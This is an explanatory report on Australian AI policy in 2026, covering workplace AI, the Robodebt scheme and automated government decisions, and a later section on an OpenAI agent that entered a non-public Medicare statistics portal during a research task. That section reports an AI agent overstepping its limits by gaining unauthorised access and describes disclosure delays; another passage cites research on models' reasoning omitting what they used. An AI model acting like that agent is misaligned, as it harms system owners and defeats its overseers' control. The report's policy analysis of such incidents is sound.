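A House of Representatives committee's inquiry into AI at work, *The Future of Work*, made 21 recommendations in early 2025. The committee asked the government to classify AI used for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. It also recommended a safety code of practice that would set limits on AI at work, according to OHS Reps' *AI and the future of work*.

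The government's reply of March 2026 groups these recommendations under three broad headings rather than accepting or rejecting each one, so it has to be read by subject. Recommendation 6 appears under all three headings.

| Subject | The government's answer | Further work it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Employers answer for decisions that AI makes or informs | The department's study of workplace laws |
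| Consultation | Existing duties apply, and unions can bargain for more | Continued talks with unions and employers |
| Discrimination | The existing ban applies, and the employer must disprove an unlawful reason | The same study |
| Surveillance | Safety law covers the risk to health, and states regulate most of the rest | The same study |
| Software design | Designers and suppliers already owe safety duties | Safe Work Australia's examination of those duties |
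| Job losses | Redundancy rules apply | Monitoring of dismissals of 15 or more people |
| Workers' data | The Privacy Act applies | Privacy reform |

The reply does not take up the code of practice or the high-risk category. The category had already lost its purpose when the government dropped mandatory guardrails in December 2025. The omission of the code matters more, because it would have needed no new Act and courts can use such codes as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. It could also have set out what a safe target system looks like for the warehouse company.

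The idea may return through a review of the model safety laws, published on 19 October 2026. The review calls for a national strategy on AI covering surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). A strategy would not impose a duty either, and changes to the model law take effect in a state or territory only when it adopts them.

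### What unions want and how employers reply

Unions want workers to have a say before employers introduce AI. In 2025 the ACTU proposed compulsory "AI implementation agreements", in which an employer would settle matters such as job security, training and privacy with its staff beforehand. In November 2026 its new secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told the parliamentary committee on AI that current rules fail to protect workers from job losses, surveillance and the use of their work to train AI without proper consent. Sugue (2026), in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, reports that Donnelly also asked for a regulator with enforcement powers. According to McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, the Australian Services Union told the same committee that the rollout of AI was "uncoordinated" and asked for more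 openness about planned changes.

Employers mainly reply that existing law is adequate, which is also the federal government's position. They argue that an employer that endangers people with software breaches the same duty as one that endangers them with a forklift, so a separate law would add paperwork and create doubt about which rule applies. They also worry that a requirement to reach agreement would amount to the veto that Rishworth ruled out, since a union could delay a harmless scheduling tool to gain leverage in a pay dispute. They fear that union inspections could expose trade secrets and customers' personal information.

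The argument from existing law is sound on what employers owe workers, but weaker on whether anyone can check that they have met those duties. A warehouse picker can see that a forklift is broken but can't see the formula that sets their targets. The New South Wales inspection power addresses that problem directly, and its notice period and guidelines are a fair response to the worry about secrets. Consent is a harder problem because a worker who can refuse only by resigning has little real choice. Individual consent would therefore protect workers less than a collective agreement or an outright ban on the worst uses.

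The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. In January 2026 the ACTU and Microsoft signed an agreement on worker consultation and AI skills, though it is not legally binding (SmartCompany, *Microsoft and ACTU Sign Landmark AI Workforce Agreement in Australia*, 2026). The federal reply cites OECD case studies in which firms often credited consultation for the success of their AI projects. This evidence is suggestive at best, since well-run firms may be more likely both to consult and to succeed. Sheard (2026), in *Why clearer rules on using AI in hiring would be a win*, argues that clearer rules on AI in recruitment would help employers as well as applicants. Business NSW's request for definitions supports this view.

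Unions and employers disagree about what should happen when consultation fails. Under present law, an employer that has consulted properly may go ahead anyway, as long as the system is safe and lawful. Unions want employers to need agreement first, at least for the most intrusive systems, and employers will not accept that. A forum without a veto or a vote is unlikely to resolve this, so any compromise it produces will probably be about how to consult.

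## How should federal agencies be held to account for automated decisions?

Administrative law, the body of rules on how governments use their powers, applies to federal agencies whether an official or a computer makes the decision. But Australia has no general statute on when agencies may automate decisions or what safeguards are needed. The Attorney-General's planned framework is supposed to fill that gap. As of 6 December 2026, the government appears not to have published a bill or a draft.

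### How Robodebt produced false debts

Centrelink, the federal welfare payment service, pays unemployed people every fortnight and reduces each payment according to what they earned in that fortnight. Tax records usually cover much longer periods. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink. If the average suggested an overpayment and the person did not supply better information, the government demanded the money back.

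As a simplified example, suppose a man earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, during which he receives no benefits. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26, so he wrongly appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no job.

If the first A$150 of income each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit and each dollar above that reduces it by 60 cents, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by 60% of A$850, or A$510 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to a debt of A$6,630, although he owes nothing.

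The arithmetic is correct, and someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight without declaring it would owe the debt. But many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a class action settlement, records that the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

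The government promised to refund that money and paid A$112 million on top. The claimants appealed against the settlement after a royal commission uncovered more evidence. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. That is an average of A$3,800 each.

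The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear way to get decisions reviewed, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms and "business rules", the written instructions a program follows. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. On automation, this committed it only to considering a law, but it now plans to make one.

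### When is a computer's output a decision?

Parliament usually gives a power to a named official, such as the secretary of a department, who can delegate it to staff. A computer cannot hold a delegation because it is not a person. An agency that wants a program to make decisions under the power therefore generally needs a law allowing it, ideally one that treats the program's output as the official's own decision.

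Since 2001, social security law has had a clause that authorises automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 Acts with such clauses, in fields including migration, biosecurity and veterans' benefits. Parliament added the clauses one at a time, so they differ in scope and safeguards. Some authorise only particular decisions, while others cover almost anything an official does under the Act.

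The Act under which Robodebt operated already let computers make decisions, but that did not make the debts lawful. The government can recover only what it overpaid, and average income does not prove an overpayment in any particular fortnight. A framework that only made the 46 clauses more consistent would not have prevented the scheme.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that a computer system generated after a tax officer entered information into it. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

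Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court, which hears appeals, sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so nobody had made the decision stated in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as computers take over more of the work.

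The majority's reasoning makes some sense for a clerical error, since otherwise a faulty template could cost the government millions of dollars. It is much harder to accept when an agency has built a system to work without anyone considering each case. The agency could disown a favourable letter, and a person who received an unfavourable one might have no "decision" to challenge. A clause that treats the computer's output as the official's decision avoids both problems, but only for the powers it covers.

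A further difficulty arises when a program does most of the assessment and an official signs the result. Under the High Court's 1990 ruling in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a reviewable decision is generally one that is final or "operative and determinative". If a program scores a benefit claim as doubtful and an officer then refuses the claim, the refusal is the decision and the score is usually only a step towards it. The claimant can still argue that a flawed score made the refusal unlawful, but only if they find out about the score.

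### How people challenge a decision

A person can challenge an agency's decision in two main ways. In merits review, the Administrative Review Tribunal examines the facts again and can substitute what it considers the "correct or preferable" decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully. Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons for a decision, but someone entitled to either kind of review can usually request them under the relevant statute.

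These routes existed throughout Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal's predecessor, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so a win helped only the person who brought the case, and almost no one else heard about it. The government did not concede a test case in the Federal Court until November 2019.

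The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level welfare decisions and that departments have a system for identifying them. Carney, a former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. That seems right about review in particular, since a tribunal hears only the cases that people bring to it.

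### When the law changes but the software does not

Robodebt's method was flawed from the start. In a later failure, the software no longer matched the law after Parliament changed it. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other tasks they must complete to receive benefits. Until 2022, the law required decision-makers to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave decision-makers discretion over whether to do so, so that they would first consider the person's circumstances, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

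The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and affected 964 job seekers. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the department decided to pause such cancellations in July 2024. Cancellation is a severe penalty because the person must wait four weeks before payments can start again. At the lowest rate in the Ombudsman's report, that wait costs the person about A$1,430, and even the usual payment is below the poverty line.

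Quality checks at the two agencies involved did not find the error. Parliament had foreseen some of the danger when it changed the law and had required the department's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, but the secretary had not done so by the time of the Ombudsman's report in August 2025. The Ombudsman also criticised the delay between finding the error and stopping the cancellations. According to the InnovationAus article *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the Ombudsman thought the department had passed the risk of wrong cancellations to job seekers.

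The department planned to resume some of the most severe penalties in late October 2026, after what it called "necessary IT changes" and better training. Welfare advocates objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

In aged care, a human assessor examines an older person and enters the results into a program, which determines the level of support. Kate Chaney, who proposed the chatbot clause, wrote in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) that neither the assessor nor a later reviewer could override the program. A reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same program. If the program gives too little weight to a particular condition, a reassessment will probably lead to the same mistake.

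According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government later allowed officials to correct results, but only if they are "clearly incorrect". The word "clearly" could exclude many borderline mistakes. Similar concerns have arisen over tools for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people.

### What the planned framework may contain

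In the joint release of July 2026, the government promises only to "better regulate" automation and refers to fair, accurate and transparent decisions, without giving a design for the framework. The consultation paper of November 2024 remains the best guide, although it sets out options without committing the government to any of them.

| Stage | Options the department raised | Difficulty it identified |
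|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess risks to rights, privacy and data security | Agencies already have to manage risk, so duties could overlap |
| While the system runs | Audit it, keep records, update it when the law changes | An update can involve large sets of new rules |
| Telling the public | Publish where agencies use automation, with statistics and business rules | Fraudsters could design claims to fit the rules |
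| Each decision | Notify the person, explain the result, refer some cases to an official | People may ignore frequent notices about minor matters |
| Afterwards | Let officials replace wrong decisions and let people seek review | Someone may already have relied on the wrong decision |

One option would let a program approve claims but send possible refusals to an official. The department pointed out that this adds cost and delay if the law allows only one answer. For example, an official could not approve a payment for a 17-year-old if the minimum age is 18. Referral is more useful when a decision involves judgement or when somebody needs to check the data.

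The framework's scope may matter as much as its safeguards. It could cover only final decisions, or also other actions such as investigations. The department also considered applying the full safeguards where a program strongly influences a decision that a human signs. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rules by having an officer click "approve" on everything the program recommends.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, its August 2025 consultation summary, reports 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses. Respondents wanted clear explanations, human intervention and few exemptions. Twenty survey responses are too few to measure public opinion, but organisations with more experience in the area made similar points. The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) called a consistent framework "imperative". The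 Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision-making by government* proposed a basic rule that agencies should not automate a decision if doing so would breach principles such as legality and fairness.

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill of her own. OPAX, a database of parliamentary records, lists the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) as before the House of Representatives, with no formal votes. According to OPAX's machine-written summary, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. It would also require risk assessments, explanations and a human override for high-risk systems, create a public register, and let the Ombudsman conduct audits. The bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support, but it gives the Attorney-General a detailed text to accept or improve.

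Patricia Sparrow, who heads the older people's group COTA Australia, argued in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that the government should not use automated systems for important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow". Her complaint is fair, because the department began consulting more than two years ago and the existing clauses remain in force while it works on the framework.

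### The December disclosure duty and the AI policy

The Privacy Act duty to disclose automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. It is separate from the framework and applies to companies as well as federal agencies. It only requires an organisation to list the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of significant decisions involved.

The duty does not require the organisation to tell a particular person that a computer decided their case, explain the result or let a human reconsider it. Under Robodebt, Centrelink could have complied by publishing a sentence saying that it used tax records and computer programs to identify debts, without mentioning averaging. The privacy regulator sought views in May on guidance about the duty (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*), and good guidance might encourage fuller descriptions.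 The government has also agreed to a right to request meaningful information about an automated decision, but this is not part of the December duty.

Agencies also follow an internal government policy on the responsible use of AI, updated in December 2025. It requires them to appoint accountable officials, keep an internal register of AI uses, assess the impact of AI tools and publish a general statement about their use of AI. The policy is not an Act, and a person harmed by a breach cannot sue for it. It also does not cover automation without AI, as Chaney points out. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, so an agency could run the same scheme today without breaching the policy.

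The agencies' statements contain some useful promises. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, which tracks changes to the statements, records the federal communications regulator's promise not to let AI make final regulatory or enforcement decisions without human judgement. Agencies can rewrite such promises whenever they like, although the tracker makes it harder to do so unnoticed.

### Would notices and registers help?

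Two cases test the proposed safeguards. One is the man with the false debt of A$6,630. The other is a hypothetical agency that uses a language model on 100,000 disability claims a year. The model reads the medical reports, recommends a decision and drafts the reasons, which an officer then signs.

A notice that a computer had calculated the debt would not have helped the man much. He needed to know that the computer had divided his yearly income by 26. A notice might prompt a closer look at the disability claimant's file, particularly if it came with the model's summary of the medical evidence. She could then spot that the summary left out her surgeon's report.

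Publicity helps only if someone can make the agency respond. A public register that included the averaging rule would have let any welfare lawyer see the flaw, but lawyers and journalists had identified it by early 2017 and the scheme continued for almost three more years.

When an agency uses a language model, there is no short rule to publish, so the register could instead record the model and version, the agency's instructions, and the results of tests on different groups of claimants. The agency would need to add an entry whenever it changed the model, because a new model can produce a different result for the same claim. Publishing every instruction would help dishonest claimants tailor their reports, so the agency might give the full text only to an independent auditor.

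### Are machine-written reasons worth having?

A good explanation of the decision would have exposed the man's false debt at once. At almost no cost, the government could have printed "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight", which he could have disproved with a letter from his former employer.

A language model can write fluent reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and newer models' written reasoning may leave out less, but an agency could not assume so.

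Generated reasons can still be useful. The law generally expects a statement of reasons to set out the important findings of fact and the evidence for them, and a tribunal can check both against the file. Human officials, too, may give reasons that differ from their real motives. But a tribunal would find it hard to detect a bias that affects many claims and appears in none of the explanations, because that requires comparing large numbers of decisions.

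### Does human review catch errors?

The Ombudsman's 2025 report quotes the royal commission's view that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". Human sign-off alone would not necessarily have saved the man with the false debt, because an officer looking at his file would have seen an income of A$26,000 and a correct division by 26. To find and correct the error, the officer would have needed payslips, the time to ask for them and the authority to cancel the debt.

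Experiments show how easily a wrong recommendation can mislead people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. These were specialists looking at the actual scans, so a benefits officer with a queue of files may not do any better.

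There is also encouraging evidence from real work at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a program to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff had their own information from the calls and case records, which is probably the main difference from Robodebt, where the file held little that would contradict the computer.

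In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review may therefore become less useful as models improve, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks.

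Suppose the invented disability model is wrong in 3% of its 100,000 recommendations, or 3,000 claims. Officers catch half of those errors but wrongly overturn 1% of the 97,000 correct recommendations.

| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 3,000 |
| Errors that officers miss | 1,500 |
| New errors that officers make | 970 |
| Total with human review | 2,470 |

At ten minutes a claim, the reviews take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly ten people's work for a year. They prevent a net 530 mistakes, which might still be worthwhile if each mistake costs someone their income. The agency could get more from the same staff by having them examine only proposed refusals and unusual cases, with enough time to read the original reports.

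Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The Attorney-General could include that requirement in the framework, for example by making an agency plant known errors among the recommendations and measure how many its officers find.

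### What an auditor would need

An audit could find errors that no single claimant or officer can see. In the disability example, experts could decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims afresh, without seeing the model's answers. If the true error rate were 3%, they would expect about 60 disagreements caused by model error, enough to estimate the rate to within about three-quarters of a percentage point. They might also notice that many of the mistakes involved translated medical reports, which would give the agency a specific problem to fix.

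For Robodebt, a much smaller sample would have been enough if the auditors had obtained payslips. For the job-seeker cancellations, they would instead have had to compare the program with the current Act. An auditor who tested only whether the program followed its own rules would have passed it.

Audits can also fail, as when the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and did not stop it. The royal commission later found that the departments had not been frank with the Ombudsman's office. The commission recommended legally requiring agencies to help the Ombudsman and strengthening the office's powers to obtain information. An auditor of automated systems would need the same access, including to legal advice, source code and past test results. A power to suspend a system would be more controversial, because a mistaken suspension could delay payments to thousands of people. One compromise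 would be to suspend only penalties and debt collection while the agency investigates.

Audits are becoming more important because individual review is under strain. Language models have sharply increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, according to Boughey (2026) in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The same tools may improve access to justice by helping people who could never have written an appeal by themselves. But if the hypothetical disability model wrongly refused 1,000 people and they all appealed, each would have to wait for a tribunal to correct the same mistake. An auditor who found the common cause could have the agency reopen all 1,000 claims, whether or not the claimants would have appealed.

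## Why did the government propose an AI safety regulator four months later?

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the government would legislate for an AI safety regulator, which was not among the five priorities of July. In June an experimental AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had broken into a government data portal, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the agency that runs the portal. As of 6 December there was no bill or exposure draft for the regulator.

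### What the agent did

Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, also runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and publishes figures about it through the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the non-public part of that service. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from another federal body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November.

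The agent retrieved public and non-public data and read some of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. OpenAI is the company responsible, but ministers have since given a similar account. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the information was aggregated and later became public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

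The direct harm was therefore small, and Albanese called it minor. People were alarmed because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. It went past a restriction to complete a harmless task. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

### Three months of silence

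The tabled documents make it possible to see where the time went.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
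| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 92 |
| 10 November | Albanese announces the regulator | 144 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited about four weeks before writing to an address that Services Australia had set up for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. Although a tip-off address is a sensible place to report a weak spot in a website, it is a poor way to tell a government that a company's AI has already used it.

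Some of the delay was in Canberra, where nine days passed after the email arrived before the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the AI Safety Institute heard about it. Services Australia also appears not to have detected the intrusion itself in the twelve weeks before the email. This is hard to reconcile with Marles's statement in November that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the government's cyber security.

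In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a post dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. The company conceded that it had botched the matter when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

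The government was under pressure for other reasons too. In late October the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security, called AI an "unprecedented" threat. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%. Those figures mostly concern people who use AI to attack networks. The Medicare incident involved no attacker in that sense, but the two stories reached the public within weeks of each other, and both gave ministers reason to act on AI.

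### Why the five priorities did not cover it

Each of the five priorities deals with harm within a particular relationship. The organisation using AI provides someone's online service, holds their data, employs them, sells to them, or is a federal agency deciding their case. OpenAI had no such relationship with Services Australia, which was not using the agent and did not know it existed.

Of the July priorities, the digital duty of care comes closest to covering AI agents that break into computers. But it applies to services available to Australians, which excludes an agent that a company tests internally. The September draft covers a chatbot that explains how to commit a crime, but has no obvious provision for a model that carries out a break-in itself. Nobody has to comply with the duty before late 2027.

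Privacy law would have mattered if the agent had copied patients' records, because OpenAI might then have collected health information without consent. As far as anyone knows, the agent copied none. Workplace safety law and consumer law did not apply because the agent directed no worker and bought nothing. The planned framework for automated decisions covers agencies' own systems, but here the agency was affected by someone else's.

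The incident took place a month before the ministers' release, but they could not have had it in mind, because even OpenAI does not seem to have known about it yet. Still, it exposed a gap in the July approach. The government had sorted AI risks by area of law, and a model that acts on its own during training did not fall under any of those areas, except perhaps the criminal law on hacking.

### The rapid review

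The government commissioned a "rapid review" in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with the cyber security agencies, the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So several of the reviewers were examining their own work. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

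In PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, officials call the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but its later cooperation constructive. They expect more incidents and note that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia. They also write that even the developers do not know the full extent of the risks.

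The table groups the review's proposals by subject.

| Subject | Problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Working with AI companies | Developers know far more than governments about how their models behave | Exchange staff, work with OpenAI's task force, encourage companies to do safety research in Australia |
| Reporting | OpenAI told the government late and through the wrong channel | Consider compulsory reports with deadlines |
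| Regulation and criminal law | The market rewards companies for moving fast | Create equally strong incentives for safety, and consider new criminal offences |
| Handling incidents | Procedures suit malicious attacks, not novel events | Share information between agencies sooner and reassess crisis plans |
| The government's own security | AI makes attacks easier | Use AI in defence, replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet |

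The fourth row explains the nine days. Staff at Services Australia knew how to deal with a website weakness and did so. But they were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so no one in government considered its policy implications early on.

Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and said work on them had begun. That commits the government to less than it seems to, because several of the recommendations are only to "consider" or "explore" something. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no reporting duty and set no start date. Albanese went further than the review on reporting, promising that notification would be mandatory, but not on criminal law, where the government is still considering its options.

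### A duty to report misaligned behaviour

The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include misaligned behaviour (broadly, an AI system doing something its developer did not intend or want) and "agentic cyber incidents" (an AI agent getting into a computer system it has no right to enter), and the Medicare incident was both.

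Australia already has several reporting duties, but none fits the June case because they all fall on the victim. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents that affect their own assets, in some cases within 12 hours. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must report serious breaches of the personal data they hold. Businesses of a certain size must report ransom payments to hackers. In June the victim knew nothing while the developer had the records, so a duty on developers would apply to the party with the information.

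Parliament would have to decide what counts as an incident, and a literal reading of "misaligned behaviour" would be unworkable. If a company carried out two billion training and test runs a year, and the agent tried something outside its instructions in one of every 100,000, the company would have to file 20,000 reports, more than any new regulator could read. If one in 1,000 of those attempts reached a computer outside the company, a rule limited to such cases would produce 20 reports. This narrower rule would have covered the Medicare incident, but not an agent that lied to its developers in a sealed test, which might be a more important warning. Parliament could require a regular summary of those cases instead of separate reports.

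Copying a foreign definition would be risky. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, but its definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. It would probably not cover an incident in which an agent read some files about health statistics.

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it starts. OpenAI identified the incident on 12 August. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of that, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agent had done. A reporting duty would therefore have to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run. Otherwise, companies would have less to report if they monitored their agents less closely.

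Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said the rule would ensure that reporting "occurs immediately" when AI goes rogue, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The rule could ensure this only for incidents that somebody has noticed.

### Criminal liability for failing to prevent harm

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

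A prosecution would be difficult. The main federal offence of unauthorised access requires someone to intend the access and know they have no authority for it. An AI agent is not a person and cannot commit an offence, and OpenAI has said the access was unintentional. A prosecutor could try to show that the company's senior managers authorised the conduct or that its culture encouraged it, but careless testing does not amount to intending to hack a government. Burke responded that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

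One of the review's two ideas is to attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". For example, a company that hid a serious incident from the regulator might commit a crime, not just incur a civil penalty. This idea is fairly conventional, but it depends on rules that do not exist yet.

The other idea is a separate "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since September 2024. If a company's employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

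The comparison with bribery is imperfect, because bribery is already a crime when an employee commits it. A model's conduct is not a crime, so Parliament would have to define which conduct is harmful. It could cover acts that would be an offence if a person did them deliberately. That would include the Medicare intrusion but exclude bad medical advice from a model. The exclusion may be right, since other laws deal with such advice.

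The burden of proof could decide most cases. As the recommendation is worded, the prosecution might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's precautions were unreasonable, using records the company holds, many of them overseas. Under the bribery model, the company would have to justify its own precautions.

Suppose two developers each have an agent that breaks into a hospital's booking system. The first tested its agent in an isolated network with staff watching, and shut it down within minutes of its escape through a previously unknown fault. The second gave its agent open internet access over a weekend and checked the logs two months later. The offence should apply only to the second developer. Whether it applies should depend on how well the developer contained the test. The absence of ordinary safeguards would not be enough by itself, because developers have good reason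 to test models without them to learn what the models can do.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a model after its developer releases it. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and instructs it to steal from a bank's customers, the model has arguably engaged in harmful conduct, and the developer is responsible because it developed the model. Under that reading, publishing a capable open-weight model would be very risky for the developer. The law could avoid this by limiting the offence to models under the developer's control.

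Criminal liability may also undermine reporting. A company that has to notify the government within days, and could be prosecuted over what it writes, will have its lawyers draft the notice. Australia addressed this problem in the Cyber Security Act 2024, which lets the government use what a hacked business tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator only for limited purposes. A similar rule for AI developers would protect what they report, but they could still be held liable for the underlying conduct if investigators proved it from other evidence.

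None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's position over the June incident, since Australian parliaments rarely make conduct criminal after the event.

### The AI Safety Institute before the incident

Until November 2026, the government's main response to risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) was the AI Safety Institute. The government announced the institute in November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million. The institute works with existing regulators, the national science agency CSIRO, and the non-profit research group Gradient Institute. Assistant minister Charlton said in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announcement that the institute would "help identify future risks" so that the government could respond.

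The institute had no power to make a company hand over a model, report an incident or stop a test. It was also very new. On 22 July, a month after the breach, Fraser (2026), writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, described the institute's general manager as recently appointed.

Its budget is small beside those of its counterparts. The sums below cover different periods, and the conversions are rough.

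| Country | Announced funding | In Australian dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.9 million | A$30 million | A$1 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | A$54 million | A$1.30 |
| Britain | £100 million at the start, in 2023 | A$200 million | A$3 |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts its institute | A$58 million | A$10 |

Singapore's figure includes research on other subjects, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The comparison with Britain matters more, because a thorough test of a frontier model costs about the same for a country of 28 million people as for one of 70 million. If Australia's money has to last four years, it comes to about A$7.5 million a year. At A$250,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

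Under the November plan, the institute would carry out independent safety assessments of frontier models, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would do this work, and the government has not answered. "Where are those people in the plan?" said the society's chief executive, Prins Ralston.

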